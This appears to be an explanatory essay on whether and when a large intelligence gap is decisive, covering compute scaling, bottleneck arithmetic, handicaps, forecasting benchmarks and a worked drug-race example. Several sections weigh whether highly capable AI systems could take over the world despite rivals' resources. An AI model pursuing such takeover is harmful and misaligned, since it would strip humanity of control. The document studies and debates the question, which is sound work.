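The earlier brain-size estimate put the gap between people and chimpanzees at twelve standard deviations. An IQ that far above average would be 280, which has no clear meaning because IQ ranks people against each other. On a bell curve, only one of the world's eight billion people would score above about 195.

One could instead measure differences in intelligence by how much more computing it takes to train a more capable machine. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the human range, from three standard deviations below average to three above, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in the effective computing used for training. At that rate, a gap of twelve standard deviations would take about 10,000 times as much. An IQ of 3,000, which people sometimes mention in these debates, would take about 10^64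 times as much, and the post suggests that such a score may be physically impossible. This conversion measures how hard a gap is to create, but not what a machine with that advantage could achieve.

A single number for intelligence also hides differences between abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people. A machine could be far beyond the human range at one part of a job and below average at another, and the weak part might determine how well it does the whole job.

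It therefore makes more sense to ask which curve fits a particular task than which curve fits intelligence in general.

### How much better anyone could do

The flattening curve suits tasks with little room for improvement. In Grace's example, if today's forks already provide 95 percent of the value a fork could have, no designer can make one more than about 5 percent better (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). Grace expects much more room for improvement where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would outdo them. Grace also reports thinking about macroeconomics with intuitions about water, which is unlikely to be the best method.

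Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences have large effects later, limit how well anyone can predict the future. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that nobody can measure the present with perfect precision, and that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the motion of large objects unpredictable surprisingly quickly. If a system is provably chaotic, extra intelligence soon stops improving predictions of it. But prediction is only one way to deal with an uncertain future. Someone who can't forecast next month's storms can still mend the roof, and an abler person might build a better one.

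How much room a task leaves for improvement can depend greatly on how improvement is measured. Grace imagines that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. A machine only slightly better than the best mathematician would then solve a problem that all of human society together couldn't. How much this matters depends on what the solution is good for.

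### When thinking is only part of the work

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much an extra unit of intelligence adds, as economists do for land or labour. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help once the planes run out.

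A bottleneck in time is easy to calculate. If a share f of the work is thinking, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking speeds up the whole job by at most 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
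| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a research team spends half its time waiting for experiments, greater intelligence can at most double its pace. Kording reaches a similar conclusion about the economy in *Intelligence saturation*, using a model in which intelligence and physical work depend on each other. In the model, physical work eventually limits output, however much intelligence is available. A commenter objected that a lack of intelligence may be holding robots back, in which case smarter AI would also loosen the physical limit.

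This objection exposes a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the work stays divided in the same way. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. By the formula, about 98 percent of the work would have to be thinking. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most five times as fast. If the true figure were close to five, about 80 percent of the work would have to be computing, and the two shares would add up to far more than 100 percent.

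Both guesses can be right if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to run smaller experiments that needed less computing. A good thinker may also need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones. Calculating f from how people do a job today can therefore make a bottleneck look more permanent than it is. But the bottleneck may be real, and even a few well-chosen experiments can take years.

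Recent experience fits the idea of bottlenecks fairly well. In a 2026 article republished by Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith observed that AI was already smarter than people in many ways, yet employment had not changed much and productivity growth was only decent. He quoted the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blamed governance and other frictions. But companies take time to adopt any new tool, so the small effect to date could also be the start of a large one.

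### Contests and starting resources

In a contest, improvement remains useful for as long as the opponent keeps competing. A slightly better fork is only slightly more useful, but a chess player who is slightly better in every position can win the whole match. Each further gain in intelligence can therefore matter more for who wins, even when it adds less to how well anyone performs.

Grace adds two qualifications. First, in a contest for a fixed prize, a brilliant player can take everything from the others without creating anything more. Second, if both sides can get the same help, neither gains an advantage. An incredible AI prosecutor would face an incredible AI defence lawyer, and trials might end much as they do now.

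Other advantages can substitute for skill, but how well depends on the contest. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Numbers were a poor substitute for skill in that game, but chess is hard for a crowd because every move has to fit one plan. Numbers help much more in the search for a mathematical proof, where one success among thousands of attempts is enough.

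People can also buy skills they lack. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, notes that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they can hire physicists. A government facing a cleverer rival could hire advisers or use AI systems of its own. The gap that matters is then between the two sides with all their help, which may be much smaller than the gap between them without it.

Greater ability can also make resources grow faster. Grace imagines two competitors, Charlotte and David, and asks why Charlotte should end up with more control just because she is cleverer, if David starts with more of everything else. One possible reason is compound growth. Suppose David starts with 100 times as much money, but Charlotte's money grows by 10 percent a year and David's by 5 percent. Charlotte catches up after about 99 years. If David had started with 1,000 times as much, she would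 need only about 50 years more. If her money grew by 50 percent a year, she would close the hundredfold gap in about 13 years.

The calculation works only if Charlotte keeps her gains and her growth rate doesn't fall as she gets richer. David might copy her methods, change the rules or take her money while he is still stronger. Grace points out that AI systems may receive no wages, because their owners keep the earnings. If the systems have nothing to reinvest, even an enormous advantage in ability would not compound in this way. David's lead could also keep growing, even though he is less able, if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones.

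### Whether a large enough gap is always decisive

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a gap in intelligence can be decisive. Their best argument is that a smarter player can win with fewer resources. Magnus Carlsen could give most people a rook and still beat them, and the weaker his opponent, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even. On this view, money, allies and weapons are like extra pieces, and a large enough gap in intelligence outweighs them.

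Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a very large gap would look to the weaker player. If a slightly better player makes a move that seems bad to you, it may be a mistake, but if Carlsen makes one, you assume that you have missed something. They call a player efficient relative to you when you can't predict that player's mistakes. They compare this to share prices, which are often wrong, but in ways that very few people can reliably predict. A plan that depends on such an opponent making a particular mistake is a bad one, even though the opponent does make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very advanced aliens couldn't count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but doubt that we could say whether the aliens' estimate was too high or too low.

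The weak point in this extrapolation is estimating how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given gap in ability. Handicap matches measure this in chess, where even a near-beginner beat the engine Leela with a large enough advantage. Nobody has measured it for money or armies. A weaker side also doesn't always need to predict its opponent's mistakes. In chess, it can trade pieces until the position is simple, and the equivalent elsewhere might be cutting off the other side's electricity.

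Grace's best argument is that there is no known reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh every other advantage. A later list of counterarguments on the AI Impacts blog repeats the point. Grace also compares advanced AI to corporations, which pursue goals and can do things no individual could. If greater capability were enough to take control, we would expect corporations to have taken it from people by now. They cause problems, but people and other organisations mostly keep them in check.

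The comparison with corporations is useful but limited, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to journalists, and because the governments that restrain them are large organisations too. The comparison suggests that rivals of similar capability can contain a very capable entity, but it is weak evidence about what happens without such rivals.

Grace does not defend Inference A for gaps of every size. Grace thinks that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree with both statements. Much of the disagreement is about the enormous range in between, where the answer depends on the exchange rate. Grace also asks why the more intelligent should win over time. Compound growth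 is part of the answer, but only for competitors who can own things and reinvest.

### Whether circumstances limit even the ablest

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay, quoted at length in the MIRI reply, that intelligence is only one part of a larger system. If success depended mainly on brains, he wrote, the rare people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. He also argued that a clever person raised in a jungle, without language or teaching, would achieve very little. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a conveyor belt in a factory where everything else runs at the old pace.

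Yudkowsky gave several answers. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean people can't reach the Moon. No person could have reinvented the strategy of the board game Go alone and then beaten the best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself, without any records of human games. So the best human performance doesn't always mark the limit of what is possible.

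Yudkowsky also wrote that he could easily imagine a world in which von Neumann was no more impressive than he was in ours, but a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's could achieve enormous things. This is the problem of the three curves again, because von Neumann's career doesn't rule out either the steepening curve or the flattening one.

Go is also an unusually favourable case for Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero was given all the rules and could play as many practice games as its computers allowed, so it did not have to wait for outside experiments. Chollet's argument is strongest where learning requires slow contact with the world. Yudkowsky replied that able agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. But finding those ways took millions of people centuries, and it is harder to know how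 quickly a single very able mind could do it.

In March 2026 Chollet restated his view in terms of how much room intelligence has left to improve. According to the Asia Times article, he described intelligence as the efficiency of a conversion, which has a maximum, and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He accepted that clever people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thought people could get most of these from external tools.

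Smith thinks Chollet may be right about intelligence but still expects machines to have very large effects. Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres, while the number of people depends on birth rates. Machines might also learn skills that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors using many small tricks, and each employee knows only some of them. A system with enough sensors could perhaps collect such tricks across a whole factory. Smith also suspects that some patterns in nature are too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. If so, a group of people would miss them no matter how good its tools were, because its members have to put their ideas into words.

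If Smith is right, a large gap in results could open up even if Chollet is also right that human intelligence is already close to optimal. Whether to call that a gap in intelligence is partly a matter of definition. But it would be a gap in what minds can do, and the weaker side in a contest would be at the same disadvantage whatever the gap was called.

### Whether people are already near the limit

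In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most testable claims of the four positions. They think games give a misleading impression of what greater intelligence can achieve, because people lose to chess programs mainly by thinking slowly, and few real tasks depend on long, fast calculations. They argue that many other tasks involve too much randomness for anyone to do much better than trained people already do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

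In slides based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks limited by their own nature, such as writing, or by missing knowledge, such as medical research. More thinking power helps most with the first kind. The distinction is sensible, but it is often hard to tell in advance which limit applies.

*AI is not normal technology* gives protein structure prediction and mathematical proofs as counterexamples. Human methods for predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent, and slow calculation had not been the obstacle. In both fields, people had been working near a human limit that they could easily have mistaken for the limit of what was possible.

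The fact that the best people all make similar errors doesn't prove that those errors can't be reduced. Suppose a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. Someone who only counts the results will learn that heads comes up a third of the time, always bet on tails, and be wrong on every third toss. A person who spots the pattern can predict every toss, as Yudkowsky shows with a similar sequence. Until somebody spots it, the errors look as unavoidable as they would with a truly random coin.

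The prediction about forecasting is close to being properly tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, about four months earlier than the institute's trend line projected. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

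The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. People did better in comparisons by the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and still led individual bots in May 2026. If the trend continued in a straight line, the bots would move ahead around June 2027. Human forecasters are improving too, because they can use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate.

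None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor yet, because they predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead, and parity is compatible with that. The market questions give them some support. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the institute's leaderboard by August 2026, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. There may be little left to predict once a price has combined what many people know, or there may be a pattern that nobody has found. If a later system took a clear and lasting lead over the market, that would support the second explanation.

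The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and the prediction was about persuading them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about an earlier set of tests, in which the largest sacrifice requested was giving a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is not normal technology* also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases are closer to the prediction, but we can't tell from them whether a machine is more persuasive than a manipulative person would be.

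Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that their claim is true almost by definition, since every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team of person and machine. Kasparov promoted such teams in chess for years, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. For any other task, one can likewise test whether the team does better than the machine alone.

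### Working through one case

The economist Jones opens a paper on AI with Amodei's question, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Answering it for a particular case takes five steps.

1. Name the task and what counts as winning. "Do better science" is too vague, but "bring a working drug to market first" is specific enough.
2. Name the gap in units that don't already assume the answer. Dwarkesh, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Error rates or success on separate tests avoid this problem.
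3. Name the headroom, and say how you know.
4. Name the bottleneck, and ask whether an abler worker could redesign the job to avoid it.
5. Name the handicap, and ask whether the weaker side can use it to buy skill or whether the abler side can gradually make it up.

Suppose two companies are racing to produce a drug. In this example, with invented numbers, designing a candidate takes two years and testing it takes eight, and each company can afford to test only one candidate at a time. The less able company started three years ago, so it will finish in seven years. The abler company is starting now. Even if it designs its candidate instantly, it needs eight years of tests and will finish a year after its rival. If greater ability only sped up design, the abler company would lose however large the gap in ability was.

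But ability may also improve the choice of candidate. Suppose the first company's candidates work 10 percent of the time and the abler company's always work. The first company then wins only if its current candidate works, so the abler company wins nine times out of ten. This advantage depends on how far ability can raise the success rate. If the human body is so unpredictable that the best possible designer succeeds only half the time, the abler company's chance of winning in the first round falls to 45 percent.

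More money can reverse the result again. If the first company had been rich enough to test 20 candidates at once, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working, it would have had an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. It would also have finished a year before its more capable rival.
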